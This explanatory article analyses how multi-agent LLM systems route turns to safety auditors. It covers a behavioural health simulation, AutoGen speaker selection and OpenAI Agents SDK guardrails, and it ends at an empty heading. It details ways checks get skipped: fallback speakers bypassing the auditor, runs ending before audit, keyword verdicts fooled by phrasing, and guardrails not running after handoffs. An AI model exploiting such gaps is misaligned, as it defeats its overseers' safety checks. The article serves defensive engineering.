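# Prompt-based controllers in multi-agent AI systems and how reliably they enforce safety checks

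## What a prompt-based controller does and how its reliability can be measured

A prompt-based controller is a language model that runs a conversation among several AI agents by following written instructions. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers, including any standing instructions from the developer. An agent is a language model that a developer has set up for a particular job, with its own prompt and sometimes tools such as a search engine or a customer database.

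A simple chatbot uses one model and one prompt for everything, while a multi-agent dialogue system splits the work among several agents. One role agent might comfort the user while another helps make a plan, and a safety auditor checks messages or draft replies for harm and can approve, change or block them. The controller decides which agent acts next. In Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat*, for instance, a model picks the next speaker based on the agents' names, their descriptions and the conversation so far.

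The terms "router" and "guardrail" overlap with these. A router is any component that sends a message to one of several models or agents. It can be a prompted model, a trained classifier (a model that only sorts text into categories) or ordinary code. A guardrail is an automatic check that can stop an input, an output or an action; OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* uses the word in this sense. Some guardrails are language models, and others are ordinary code, which always gives the same result for the same facts.

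Developers like prompt-based controllers because they are flexible. Changing the system's behaviour means editing a few sentences, and the controller can handle messages that nobody anticipated. This flexibility is a drawback for safety. The model usually follows an instruction such as "call the safety auditor whenever the user may be at risk", but nothing outside the model enforces it, so someone has to measure how often the model complies.

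### One turn of the conversation

Suppose a user tells a support chatbot that he has not slept for days and cannot see the point of anything. The software stores the message and gives the controller its prompt, a list of available agents, the new message, and some part of the earlier conversation, called the history window. The controller outputs the names of one or more agents. The software then calls those agents to draft replies, and in some systems another agent merges the drafts into one. The auditor receives the draft, perhaps with the user's message, and returns a verdict. If the auditor approves the draft, the software sends it to the user. If the draft needs changes, the auditor rewrites it or sends it back for revision. If the auditor blocks it, the software might send a fixed message with a crisis line's number or bring in a human.

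Reliability depends heavily on implementation details that may seem minor. If the history window holds only the last few messages, neither the controller nor the auditor can detect earlier warning signs, and OpenAI has noted that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across messages. The controller may also return unusable output, such as the name of an agent that does not exist, so the developer must decide in advance how the system will handle it.

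### Who calls the auditor

In the simplest arrangement, code calls the auditor on every turn, whatever the controller has chosen. *A Safety-Aware Role-Orchestrated Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Behavioral Health Communication Simulation* (Cho, 2026) describes a simulation that works this way.

Alternatively, the controller can choose when to call the auditor. An auditor that joins a Selector Group Chat as a participant acts only when the model picks it, unless the developer writes a function that overrides the choice. A single agent can also choose when to run a safety check. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes an agent whose model plans, decides whether to write out a safety check, and then acts or refuses. Because the check is optional, the agent does not have to reason about safety at every step.

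The last option is a separate classifier that monitors the traffic and triggers the safety response itself. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer support assistant at Airbnb that handles millions of conversations a month. Dedicated models detect safety-sensitive content and send it to human staff regardless of the orchestrator's decision ("orchestrator" is another name for a controller). The engineers set the safety detector to miss few cases and accepted more false positives as a result.

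The check depends on the controller's judgement only when the controller chooses whether to run it. In the other two arrangements, a bad controller can still do harm, for example by picking the wrong role agent, but it cannot skip the audit.

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in small simulated office workflows. In one, the system had to choose a reviewer for a contract, and only one reviewer had the policy evidence that the review required. The system assigned the work to someone else in 149 of 240 runs (62%), with rates for individual models ranging from 17% to 92%. In another workflow, a specialist agent could ask what the person behind a request was allowed to see. It never asked in 90 runs, and restricted information reached an unauthorised person in 70 of them. When a repaired version included the requester's permissions with the request, no restricted information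 leaked in 20 new runs on one model.

These percentages do not transfer to a safety auditor in a conversation, because Ma and colleagues designed the two workflows to expose such failures and neither includes one. Later steps also limited the damage, and the failure persisted through approval in only 6 of the 240 contract runs. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a model will use a check just because it is there.

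### Four rates and one product

Four rates describe how well the arrangement works.

- The invocation rate is the share of risky turns on which the system calls the auditor at all.
- The detection rate is the share of risky turns shown to the auditor that it flags.
- The correction rate is the share of those correct flags that lead to an effective correction, so that the harmful reply stays unsent and the user gets a suitable one.
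- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless turns that the auditor flags.

The first three multiply:

chance of catching a risky turn = invocation rate × detection rate × correction rate

Suppose a controller calls the auditor on 95% of risky turns, the auditor flags 90% of the risky turns it reviews, and 95% of the flags lead to an effective correction. The chance of catching one risky turn is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.81. If code calls the auditor every time, the first factor becomes 1 and the chance rises to 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86. In a conversation with five risky turns, the chance of catching all five, if errors are independent, is about 35% when the controller makes the call and about 46% when code does. If a classifier triggers the auditor instead, its detection rate becomes the first factor, so a poor classifier could do worse than a good controller.

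The 95% figure is invented, and the real rate may be higher or lower. To measure it, a developer can label each test message with the agents it needs and compare the labels with the agents the controller calls. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) reports such a test on 120 queries that needed 277 agent calls in total. The orchestrator chose exactly the right set of agents for 113 queries and made 98.9% of the necessary calls. This is a good result for routing in general, but an average over all agents can hide a low rate for the one that matters. The orchestrator missed about three calls. If those had been the only three calls that required a safety auditor, the average would have been the same, but the auditor's invocation rate would have been zero.

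The correction rate gets the least attention and may be the weakest of the three factors. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on simulated airline and retail service tasks, with a verifier that could reject an action and ask for another. The verifier stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules. After at least one such intervention, the agent finished its task in 21% of cases at best and in almost none at worst. The setup allowed three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejected all three, the software accepted the last one by default, so an action that broke the rules could go through even though the verifier had correctly rejected it.

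In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) therefore treat checking a plan and enforcing the verdict as separate problems. They recommend judging enforcement by the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. In the experiments of Sah and colleagues, that rate stayed below 5% in most settings. Dantas and colleagues note that this finding comes from a single study and needs replication. Stronger models than these two may well recover better from a rejection. Completing a booking also differs from giving a distressed person a decent answer, but the general point still applies to dialogue, because if a reply is blocked and nothing suitable replaces it, the person gets no help.

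### When errors come together

The five-turn figures above assumed that misses are independent, meaning that a miss on one turn does not change the chance of a miss on the next. In real conversations, misses probably cluster, because the same controller prompt is applied to the same user's writing style on every turn. The conversation history also grows, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions.

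Clustering raises both the chance of catching every risky turn and the chance of missing every one. In the extreme case, a system with the 81% figure either catches all five risky turns in a conversation or misses all five. Its chance of catching all five is then 81%, compared with 35% if the turns were independent, and its chance of missing all five is 19%, compared with roughly 1 in 4,000. If any one bad reply can do serious damage, the chance of catching all five matters most. If a single good intervention would be enough, because the user then phones a crisis line, the chance of missing all five matters most, and clustering greatly increases it.

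Within one turn, dependence between the controller's errors and the auditor's matters little. Suppose a developer measures the three example rates separately, each over all risky turns. The true chance of a catch must then lie between 0.80 and 0.90, however much the errors overlap. It can't exceed 0.90, the lowest of the three rates, because every step has to succeed.

Overlap does far more damage where one check exists to back up another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that both accept the same false claim:

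shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models share an error on 0.5% of false claims. If the better model errs only where the other does, they share an error on 5%, ten times as many. On one of the measures that Gorbett and colleagues used, picking models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

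*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) also tested whether safety checks fail independently, using 560 actions that a software agent ought not to take. Two LLM judges (language models that classify text) each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. When one judge was paired with a layer of coded rules, both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. This is decent evidence that checks of different kinds fail more independently than two models do. However, the tests used labelled examples, and nobody was trying to outwit the checks. On a set of cases that the rules did not target, the rules alone missed more than half.

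In a dialogue system, the relevant pair is often the role agent, which writes replies, and the auditor, which checks them. If the role agent misses a veiled warning and writes a cheerful reply, an auditor running on the same model may miss the warning too. A detection rate measured on harmful text from other sources could therefore overstate how well the auditor catches problems in its own system's drafts.

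### The cost of false alarms

An auditor can easily raise its detection rate by flagging almost everything. But because risky turns are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose that one turn in 1,000 is risky, and the auditor flags 90% of risky turns and 2% of harmless ones. In 100,000 turns, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 risky ones but also flags 1,998 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are real.

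Real rates can be lower than one in 1,000. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, about 2% of the same auditor's alarms would be real. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

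Test results can hide this. If half the test set were risky and half harmless, 98% of the invented auditor's alarms would be right. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, warns that such balanced sets overstate how trustworthy the flags will be in use, and instead gives figures that assume 1%, 5% or 10% of text is harmful. Lowering the false alarm rate is usually the best way to make flags more trustworthy. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks when one interaction in 1,000 is an attack. With a 1% false alarm rate, 8.3% of its interventions are correct, and cutting the rate to 0.1% raises this to 47.4%. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm an unneeded intervention does. Locking a user out of a conversation, or sending a stranger to check on him, does far more harm than adding a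 line about where to find support.

This is the best argument for letting the controller choose when to call the auditor. Suppose the controller in the invented example calls it on 95% of risky turns and only 5% of harmless ones. False alarms fall from 1,998 to about 100, and nearly half of all alarms are real. In exchange, the system misses four or five risky turns that the auditor would have flagged. Some developers would accept that tradeoff. The estimate of false alarms is optimistic, because the auditor is probably more likely than usual to flag the harmless turns that the controller sends it. A classifier could do the same filtering at a threshold that the developer has tested and fixed.

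Rarity also makes the rates hard to measure. Zhao and colleagues found that most safety-sensitive categories each appeared in well under 0.1% of turns, too few to estimate from replayed traffic how often the system missed each category. If one turn in 1,000 is risky, a sample of 10,000 turns contains about ten risky turns. An auditor that catches nine of those ten has a measured detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 98%. Developers such as OpenAI therefore also test on collections of difficult conversations. These contain enough risky turns for a precise estimate, but OpenAI cautions that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

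## A behavioural health simulation with a safety agent on every turn

Cho's simulation, whose auditor runs on every turn, generates supportive replies to people talking about their mental health. Cho, an informatics researcher at the University of California, Irvine, describes it as a tool for studying such conversations, not a clinical intervention. It runs on transcripts of old interviews, so nobody received its replies.

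### Six agents and a controller

Four content agents write draft replies. The Empathizer acknowledges feelings, the Motivator encourages, the Planner suggests practical steps, and the Cognitive Restructurer uses a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy to help the person question a negative thought. A fifth agent, the Director, merges the drafts. The sixth, the Responsible Agent, is the safety auditor.

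The controller's prompt includes transition rules for when to move from one role to another. Because these rules are stated in the prompt, the model has to interpret them again on each turn. The controller's history window holds up to three earlier utterances.

One turn breaks down into seven steps:

1. A new utterance arrives.
2. The software adds up to three earlier utterances as context.
3. The controller applies the transition rules and picks one or more content agents.
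4. Each chosen agent drafts a reply.
5. The Director merges the drafts.
6. The Responsible Agent audits the merged reply.
7. The system outputs the final reply.

In an invented example, a man has said that he sleeps badly and that his sister phoned every week until she died. He now adds that he doesn't see why he would bother making plans. One transition rule in this example is to acknowledge grief before giving advice. The controller picks the Empathizer and the Cognitive Restructurer and leaves out the Planner. The Empathizer writes that the silence must be lonely and asks whether he ever thinks about ending his life. The Cognitive Restructurer asks whether anything he planned last month went better than he expected. The Director merges the two drafts and, to keep the reply short, cuts the question about suicide. The Responsible Agent can then notice the omission and restore the question.

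It might not notice, because every sentence in the merged reply is kind and harmless. The fault is an omission, which is harder to spot than a dangerous suggestion. If the man had mentioned five utterances earlier that he had given his dog away, that remark would also have dropped out of the context by now.

### Seven interviews and 1,370 audits

The transcripts come from DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 interviews that researchers use to study signs of depression. A person in another room controls the interviewer, an animated character called Ellie ("WOZ" stands for Wizard of Oz). Ellie has 191 possible prompts, ranging from questions about sleep to brief expressions of sympathy (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026, *When Consistency Becomes Bias*). The interviews also cover past diagnoses, therapy and disturbing thoughts, so they suit a test of supportive dialogue better than small talk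 would.

Cho used seven of these interviews and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. The Director and the Responsible Agent each ran 1,370 times, and the Director took about 3.5 seconds per run. GPT-4-turbo also scored 50 of the responses as an LLM judge. Cho measured the structure of the replies, the variety of conversational functions and the amount of computation used. Cho concludes that the agents played clearly different roles and worked together coherently, with a predictable slowdown.

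The delay could be considerable in a live chat. At least three model calls must run in sequence, because the Director needs the drafts and the auditor needs the merged reply. If each call took as long as the Director's, the user would wait more than ten seconds.

The system ran about 196 times per interview, which suggests that many of the "turns" it replied to were fragments. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) report that the average participant in *DAIC-WOZ* speaks roughly 1,600 to 1,750 tokens (words or parts of words) per interview. If Cho's seven interviews were typical, the system replied once for every eight or nine tokens the participant spoke. The transcripts do split long answers over several lines. In one interview that Burdisso and colleagues print, the participant explains leaving therapy in pieces, one of which is just "one day i just". A system working line by line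 would have to comfort or advise someone mid-sentence, and a window of three earlier utterances might not reach back to the start of the same answer.

Recorded interviews are also limited as test material because the participant's next line is the same whatever the system replies. The experiment can therefore assess the text of a reply but not its effect on anyone.

### The case for building oversight into the system

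Cho argues that a single agent struggles to perform several conversational functions and stay safe at the same time. Its one prompt must cover comforting, motivating, planning and checking its own safety, and these instructions can conflict. Splitting the jobs among several agents lets one of them handle only safety. It also makes the system easier to inspect than a single model, because it produces intermediate drafts. If a harmful sentence appears in the final reply, a developer can use the drafts to see whether the Planner wrote it, the Director introduced it while merging, or the auditor added it during a rewrite.

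*Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of counselling chatbots. Only three even briefly mentioned potential harms, and none systematically audited its model for safety in high-risk situations. Given these gaps, it is reasonable to design a system in which an auditor checks every reply.

The traceability argument seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on how good the auditor is. The argument that a dedicated agent makes replies safer needs evidence about what the auditor catches, and auditing models vary a good deal in accuracy.

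### What 1,370 audits can prove

The safety audit is a fixed part of the flow, and the prompt chiefly decides which content agents speak, although Cho credits the prompt-based controller in the abstract with enforcing "continuous safety auditing". The auditor and the Director each ran 1,370 times, but this is no evidence that a language model would reliably call an auditor if the call were optional.

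If the model had chosen to call the auditor every time, the result would have been impressive. With 1,370 calls in 1,370 independent opportunities, we could be 95% confident that the controller skipped the auditor less than about 0.2% of the time. Even then, most of the turns were probably harmless, and a controller could behave differently on the risky ones.

Making the audit a fixed step is still a good decision, but it does not establish the detection rate or the correction rate. Cho reports neither of these, nor the false alarm rate or the number of replies the auditor changed, so the results do not show what happened after an objection. The activation count would be the same whether the auditor approved all 1,370 replies without comment or rewrote a hundred of them.

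The transcripts alone could not provide a detection rate, because someone would first have to label the risky turns. DAIC-WOZ includes each participant's score on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, but that score applies to the whole interview. The PHQ-8 also omits the question about suicidal thoughts found in the longer PHQ-9. In the part of the collection that Burdisso and colleagues describe, 42 of 142 participants count as depressed. Seven interviews chosen at random would include about two such people, which is little evidence for any claim about how the auditor handles serious distress.

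The prompt does control which content agents are chosen, but choosing the Planner doesn't guarantee that the reply will contain a plan. In *AROMA* (2026), a model that received a fresh role instruction on every turn carried out a directive role 88.5% of the time early in a conversation but only 25.0% near the end. The decline may be smaller for Cho's agents, since their short window keeps the context from filling up.

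### Utterances of one or two tokens

Before running the simulation, Cho removed every utterance shorter than three tokens. Much of what this filter removes is noise. In the interview excerpt from Burdisso and colleagues, it would drop lines such as "so" and "eh". When Ellie asks about disturbing thoughts, the participant answers in three lines: "no i wouldn't say", "disturbing" and "no". The filter would drop the last two, but the first would still convey the meaning.

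Other short answers are not accompanied by a longer line that conveys the same information. Watawana and colleagues print an exchange from a sister collection in which Ellie asks whether the participant still goes to therapy and gets the answer "yes". The filter would remove that answer, just as it would remove "yes", "sometimes" or "not anymore" in reply to the question about disturbing thoughts. In an interview, the question often contains the substance and the answer only confirms or denies it, so the most important replies can be among the shortest. If the agents also see only the participant's side, the surrounding lines may not show that the subject came up.

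The claim that the auditor sees everything therefore holds only for utterances that survive the filter. The auditor is never invoked on the others, which are also missing from the context for later turns. Suppose that one risky utterance in ten is under three tokens. The auditor's invocation rate on risky utterances would then be 90%, lower than the 95% of the invented controller in the earlier example, which was free to skip the audit. The true share is unknown, but a clinician could easily find it by reading the deleted lines next to the questions that prompted them.

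Cho acknowledges that the filtering may omit short utterances with emotional significance, and describes the study's limitations as deliberate design choices rather than implementation faults. That is a fair defence for a simulation of how agents divide up work, but in a live system the same filter would delete some people's answers to the most important questions. A safer version would attach each short answer to the question before it, so that the auditor could tell what a "yes" was answering.

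### A response labelled "inappropriate"

The scored sample used twelve labels for the intent of a response, and all twelve, including "inappropriate", appeared at least once. The text labelled "inappropriate" could have been a reply that the auditor approved or a draft that it later corrected, or the label could be a mistake. The label therefore doesn't prove that a bad reply got past the auditor.

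If the text was a final reply, the auditor missed a problem or failed to fix it. If it was a draft, the system may have worked as intended, and the example would be the study's best evidence that the auditor had problems to correct. Comparing the text before and after the audit would show which it was.

The sample is too small to estimate precisely how common such responses were. If exactly one of 50 randomly chosen responses deserved the label, the 95% confidence interval for their frequency would run from about 0.4% to 10.5%, or about five to 145 of the 1,370 responses.

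### The judge and the missing baseline

The scores also depend on which model does the scoring. In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) had newer models rescore replies from an existing mental health benchmark. GPT-4.1 gave the replies lower marks than GPT-4 Turbo, the judge Cho used, had given them. The drop was especially large for empathy and active listening, which are central to the purpose of Cho's content agents, while safety scores changed less. Only a comparison with human ratings could show which model's scores were more accurate.

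LLM judges have been compared with human experts for other systems, and the results are discouraging for counselling. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies that report correlations between the two, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. Open-ended counselling is towards the bottom of that range. In one study, GPT-4o's correlation with experts was only 0.48 on subjective aspects of safety in counselling responses, so its scores account for less than a quarter of the variation in the experts' scores. Cho's study had no human raters, although 18 of the 20 studies in the earlier review did. Cho names evaluation with humans in the loop as future work.

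The judge's leniency would matter less if it had scored two systems side by side, since it might have inflated both scores equally. Cho's abstract mentions a comparison with a single-agent baseline, but the paper gives no figures for one. The main argument for the design, that several agents do better than one, is therefore untested.

The nearest substitute is a trial of a different system. In *Structure Matters*, Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to one of three therapy chatbots for eight days. All three used GPT-4o. The first had several agents and moved through twelve stages of a therapy programme. Code tracked the stage, and a model judged when the user had said enough to move on. The second gave the same prompts to a single agent, and the third was a plain chatbot with no therapy material.

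Participants rated the multi-agent version as more natural, at 3.96 out of 5 against 3.04 for the single agent and 3.21 for the plain chatbot. None of the other differences was statistically significant, and the plain chatbot had the highest average for empathy. The multi-agent version's messages were a little over half as long as the single agent's, which may explain part of the gain in naturalness. It also had a long-term memory and a smarter way of choosing exercises, so the trial doesn't show that the division into agents alone caused the gain. The result gives some support to the idea that structure improves a conversation, but Elahimanesh and colleagues did not measure safety.

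A proper test of Cho's system would compare four versions: a single agent and a team of agents, each with and without the auditor. Adding an auditor to a single agent is easy, and code can call it on every turn there too. If the audited single agent caught as many problems as the full system, the safety benefit would come from the audit, and the four content agents would be worth keeping only for other benefits, such as better replies or easier inspection.

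### Repeating the experiment

No replication or follow-up appears to have come out by early December 2026, and an exact replication is no longer possible through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page scheduled both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo for shutdown on October 23, 2026, and endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* lists both as gone. The two models dated from March and November 2023. A current model would probably write better drafts and audit them better, so Cho's results are weak evidence of how well the same design would perform today.

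A new version would be more useful if it measured what the original left out. A researcher could insert 100 risky utterances into the transcripts, some only one or two words long, along with 100 harmless ones that sound similar. The system would log each draft, the auditor's verdict and the final reply, and clinicians who did not know the verdicts would judge whether each final reply was adequate. If the auditor caught 90 of the 100 risky utterances, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 83% to 94%. The false alarm rate would be the share of harmless utterances that the auditor flagged, and the correction rate would be the share of correctly flagged cases in which the clinicians judged the final reply adequate.

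## How two agent frameworks choose the next speaker and where their checks run

Cho's software runs the audit at a fixed point in every turn. Many developers don't write that part themselves but build on a toolkit, a library of ready-made code for running agents, and its defaults help determine which checks run. Two widely documented toolkits are Microsoft's AutoGen and OpenAI's Agents SDK (software development kit). In AutoGen's Selector Group Chat, a central controller picks every speaker. In the Agents SDK, the agent currently handling the conversation can pass it to another.

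### How AutoGen's selector picks a speaker

In a Selector Group Chat, a model picks an agent, the agent writes a message, and the software sends it to all the other agents. The software then checks whether the conversation should end, for example because it has reached a maximum number of messages. If not, the model picks again.

For each choice, the software fills in a template called the selector prompt. The default template, printed in Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams*, describes the task as a role-play game and asks the model to return only the next role. It has three blanks:

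- The "roles" blank takes each candidate's name and description, one candidate per line.
- The "participants" blank takes a list of the candidates' names.
- The "history" blank takes the conversation so far, with the speaker's name before each message.

Suppose a support chat has a Comforter, a Planner and an Auditor, whose description is "Checks replies for harm". The user writes that he has stopped sleeping, and the Comforter replies. By default, the software leaves the last speaker off the list of candidates, so the model must choose between the Planner and the Auditor. The Auditor's own prompt may require it to review every reply, but the selector prompt includes only the Auditor's name and description, which don't specify when it must act.

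The developer can add the missing rule to a custom selector prompt, but the model may still break it. *AutoGen SelectorGroupChat Not Maintaining Agent Continuity for Health-Related Chat Flow*, a bug report, describes a chat in which "i have head ache" correctly went to a healthcare agent. The follow-up answers "its mild around my temples" and "yes to light" went to a supervisor agent, which told the user to keep talking to the healthcare agent. The developer had already rewritten the selector prompt several times to stress the history and keep the same agent. One bug report can't establish an error rate, and a better model might have chosen correctly. Still, like the short answers that Cho's filter removed, these make sense only alongside the question.

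Hostile text in a shared conversation can also influence routing, because the selector reads it along with everything else.

### When the model names no valid speaker

The model answers in text, so the software has to match the answer to a candidate. If the answer contains no valid choice, the software prompts the model again, up to a default limit of three attempts. If all three fail, it picks the previous speaker, or the first agent on the list if no agent has spoken yet.

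AutoGen used to stop with an error instead. Microsoft's *Don't throw an exception when model makes a mistake* added the retries and the fallback, which helped the group chat work with Llama, a family of models from Meta. The fallback keeps a conversation going, but it is a poor default for a safety check. In the example, three unusable answers would send the conversation back to the Comforter, which would write a second message while its first was still unaudited.

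The fallback also contradicts the rule against repeated speakers, as reported in issue 7471 in AutoGen's public bug tracker, because it picks the previous speaker, the one agent that the software has just excluded. If the selector keeps failing, the same agent can keep speaking indefinitely. A fix proposed by extrasmall0 (2026), *fix(agentchat): respect allow_repeated_speaker=False in selector fallback*, would choose at random from the remaining candidates. It was still open in late April 2026, and only its author had commented. It would break the loop, but in the example it would pick the Auditor only half the time, so a fallback that always picks the Auditor would be safer.

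If each attempt failed 5% of the time and the failures were independent, all three would fail about once in 8,000 choices. The real rate is probably higher, because every attempt uses much the same prompt and conversation. Even so, current models should rarely fail to copy a name from a short list. They are more likely to choose a valid but wrong name, such as the Planner when the Auditor should speak, and retries don't correct that error.

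### Using code to force a check

Microsoft advises developers not to overload the selector prompt. A model like GPT-4o can handle a condition for when each agent should speak, but a small model such as Phi-4 needs a simpler prompt. Microsoft suggests that developers who write several conditions per agent consider using a custom selection function or splitting the task into smaller ones. Models newer than GPT-4o can follow longer instructions, so prompt length is a weaker reason to put a safety rule in code than the fact that code applies the rule every time.

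A custom selection function receives the conversation and returns the name of the next speaker. If it returns "None", Python's word for no value, the model chooses as usual. The developer can therefore fix the moves that matter for safety and leave the others to the model. In one of Microsoft's samples, the function sends every sum from a calculating agent to a checking agent, and sends the work back if the checker answers "Incorrect!". The same pattern would work for the support chat:

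1. If the user wrote the last message, return "None" and let the model choose who replies.
2. If the Comforter or the Planner wrote it, return the Auditor.
3. If the Auditor asked for a revision, return the agent that wrote the draft.
4. If the Auditor approved the draft, end the run.

The selector can no longer skip the audit, but AutoGen can still end the run before the audit happens, because it checks its stopping conditions before choosing the next speaker. If the limit is 25 messages and the 25th is a draft from the Planner, the run ends with that draft unaudited. Similarly, the arithmetic sample stops when a message contains "Correct!", so the calculating agent could end the run by writing that word itself.

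Forcing the Auditor to speak next also doesn't stop the user from seeing an unchecked draft. AutoGen can deliver messages to the application as the agents produce them, so an application that displays each one immediately will show the Comforter's draft before the Auditor has reviewed it. To prevent this, the developer has to hold each draft until the Auditor approves it.

Code can also limit the model's options without choosing for it. In AutoGen, a candidate function narrows the list the model picks from. However, extrasmall0 found that the fallback ignores the filtered list, so after three failed attempts AutoGen could presumably select an agent that the function had ruled out. AG2's *GroupChat* describes a similar feature in AG2, a separately developed version of AutoGen. The developer lists which agents may speak after each agent, so if only the Auditor may follow the Planner, the model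 has no other option.

AutoGen's GraphFlow fixes the order of the agents as a graph. One of Microsoft's samples sends a poem from a writer to a reviewer, then to a translator if the reviewer writes "APPROVE" or back to the writer if the reviewer writes "REJECT". The code guarantees that the review happens, but the next step depends only on whether the reviewer's message contains one of those words. The message "I cannot APPROVE this" would therefore satisfy the condition for approval. A fixed verdict field with two permitted values would avoid this problem.

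### Microsoft has replaced AutoGen

AutoGen still works, but Microsoft has stopped adding features to it. According to Atlan's *What is AutoGen*, the last feature release, version 0.7.5, came out on September 30, 2025, and Microsoft announced two days later that AutoGen was entering maintenance mode. VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* quotes the company's promise to keep providing bug fixes and security patches. The project's front page, Microsoft's *AutoGen*, now describes it as community managed and directs new users to Microsoft Agent Framework, which is ready for production use. So a team that relies on the speaker fallback should not count on Microsoft to repair it.

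The new framework also has group chats and custom selection functions, but "None" has a different meaning there. In Chaganti's example in *Group chat workflows in Microsoft Agent Framework*, returning "None" ends the conversation. The four-step function above returns "None" after the user's message, so if a developer moved it across unchanged, the chatbot would never reply. That mistake is easy to notice. It would be harder to notice a selection function that returned "None" straight after a draft, because the run would end before the audit and the conversation might look normal.

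### Handoffs in OpenAI's Agents SDK

OpenAI is still developing the Agents SDK quickly, so developers should retest their safety checks when they upgrade. It released version 0.26.0 of the Python edition on November 24, 2026, and has published more than 100 versions since March 2025 (OpenAI, 2026).

A handoff transfers the conversation from one agent to another. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the software presents each possible handoff to the model as a tool, with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". The model can call the tool or continue without a handoff. If it calls the tool, the software runs the receiving agent, which receives the whole conversation by default. A developer can filter the history first, for example by removing the records of tool calls. This shortens the prompt, but an aggressive filter could remove earlier signs of risk, as a short history window could.

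The developer can also write code that makes a handoff available only under certain conditions. After a suicide alert, for example, the code could disable every handoff away from the crisis agent, so the model couldn't send the user back to billing. Without such a condition, the model chooses whether to transfer the user.

An agent can instead call another agent as a tool and write the reply itself. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends choosing between the two based on which agent should be responsible for the reply. The choice also determines which guardrails run, so it affects safety.

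### Which checks run in a chain of three agents

The SDK has three kinds of guardrail. An input guardrail checks the user's message and runs only for the first agent in the chain. An output guardrail checks the reply and runs only for the agent that produces the final output. A tool guardrail runs whenever an agent calls the tool that the developer attached it to.

In an invented example, a Triage agent receives a message and hands the conversation to a Planner. The Planner looks up free appointments with a calendar tool and searches the web for local services, then hands over to a Comforter, which writes the reply. The developer has given each agent an input and an output guardrail, and has attached a tool guardrail to the calendar tool.

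| Agent | Input guardrail | Output guardrail | Tool guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (first) | Runs | Doesn't run | None on the handoff |
| Planner (middle) | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Runs on the calendar tool, but not on web search |
| Comforter (last) | Doesn't run | Runs | No tools |

Only two of the six guardrails on the agents run. The web search has no tool guardrail because the SDK supports tool guardrails only on function tools, which run the developer's own code. They don't apply to tools that OpenAI hosts, such as web search, or to built-in tools, such as the one for running shell commands. OpenAI notes that they don't apply to handoffs either, although the SDK presents handoffs to the model as tools.

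These limits make sense because input guardrails are for what the user writes and output guardrails are for what the user receives. Checking every internal message would take time and might add little. The danger is that the model's routing decisions can determine which guardrail runs. Suppose the developer gives only the Comforter an output guardrail, because it is supposed to answer anyone in distress. If Triage answers a distressed user itself, no output guardrail runs. The output guardrail's invocation rate is then the share of risky turns that end with the Comforter, so the check again depends on a prompted model's decision. Developers can solve this by attaching the same output guardrail to every agent that could write the final reply.

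The user's next message can cause a similar problem. A handoff lasts only within one run, and a new message normally starts a new run. If the developer starts that run with the Comforter to spare the user from repeating triage, the Comforter becomes the first agent and triage's input guardrail no longer runs. If the check for suicidal intent is only in that guardrail, it covers the first message but not the later ones, when the user may be starting to open up.

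A developer can mark a tool as needing human approval, and the SDK then pauses before the tool runs, even when the agent calling it received the conversation through a handoff. For actions with serious consequences, such as cancelling an appointment, this is more dependable than a guardrail on one of the agents.

### Parallel and blocking checks

An input guardrail can run before the agent starts (blocking) or at the same time (parallel). The Agents SDK uses parallel guardrails by default. If a blocking guardrail rejects the input, the agent never runs. If the guardrail takes one second and the agent takes four, the user waits about five seconds with a blocking guardrail and four with a parallel one.

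However, a parallel guardrail can object too late. If the agent cancels an appointment half a second into the run, an objection after one second can't prevent it. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may already have used tools by the time the guardrail objects. The SDK also had a bug that let tools execute in streamed runs after an input guardrail had objected. The April 2026 release notes in NewReleases' *openai-agents 0.14.1* list a fix.

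For a chatbot that only writes text, a parallel check can be as safe as a blocking one if the software waits for the result before showing anything. If it streams the reply word by word, the user may read the beginning before the guardrail stops it. Output guardrails always run after the agent has finished, so the software should wait for their results too.

### What happens when a check breaks

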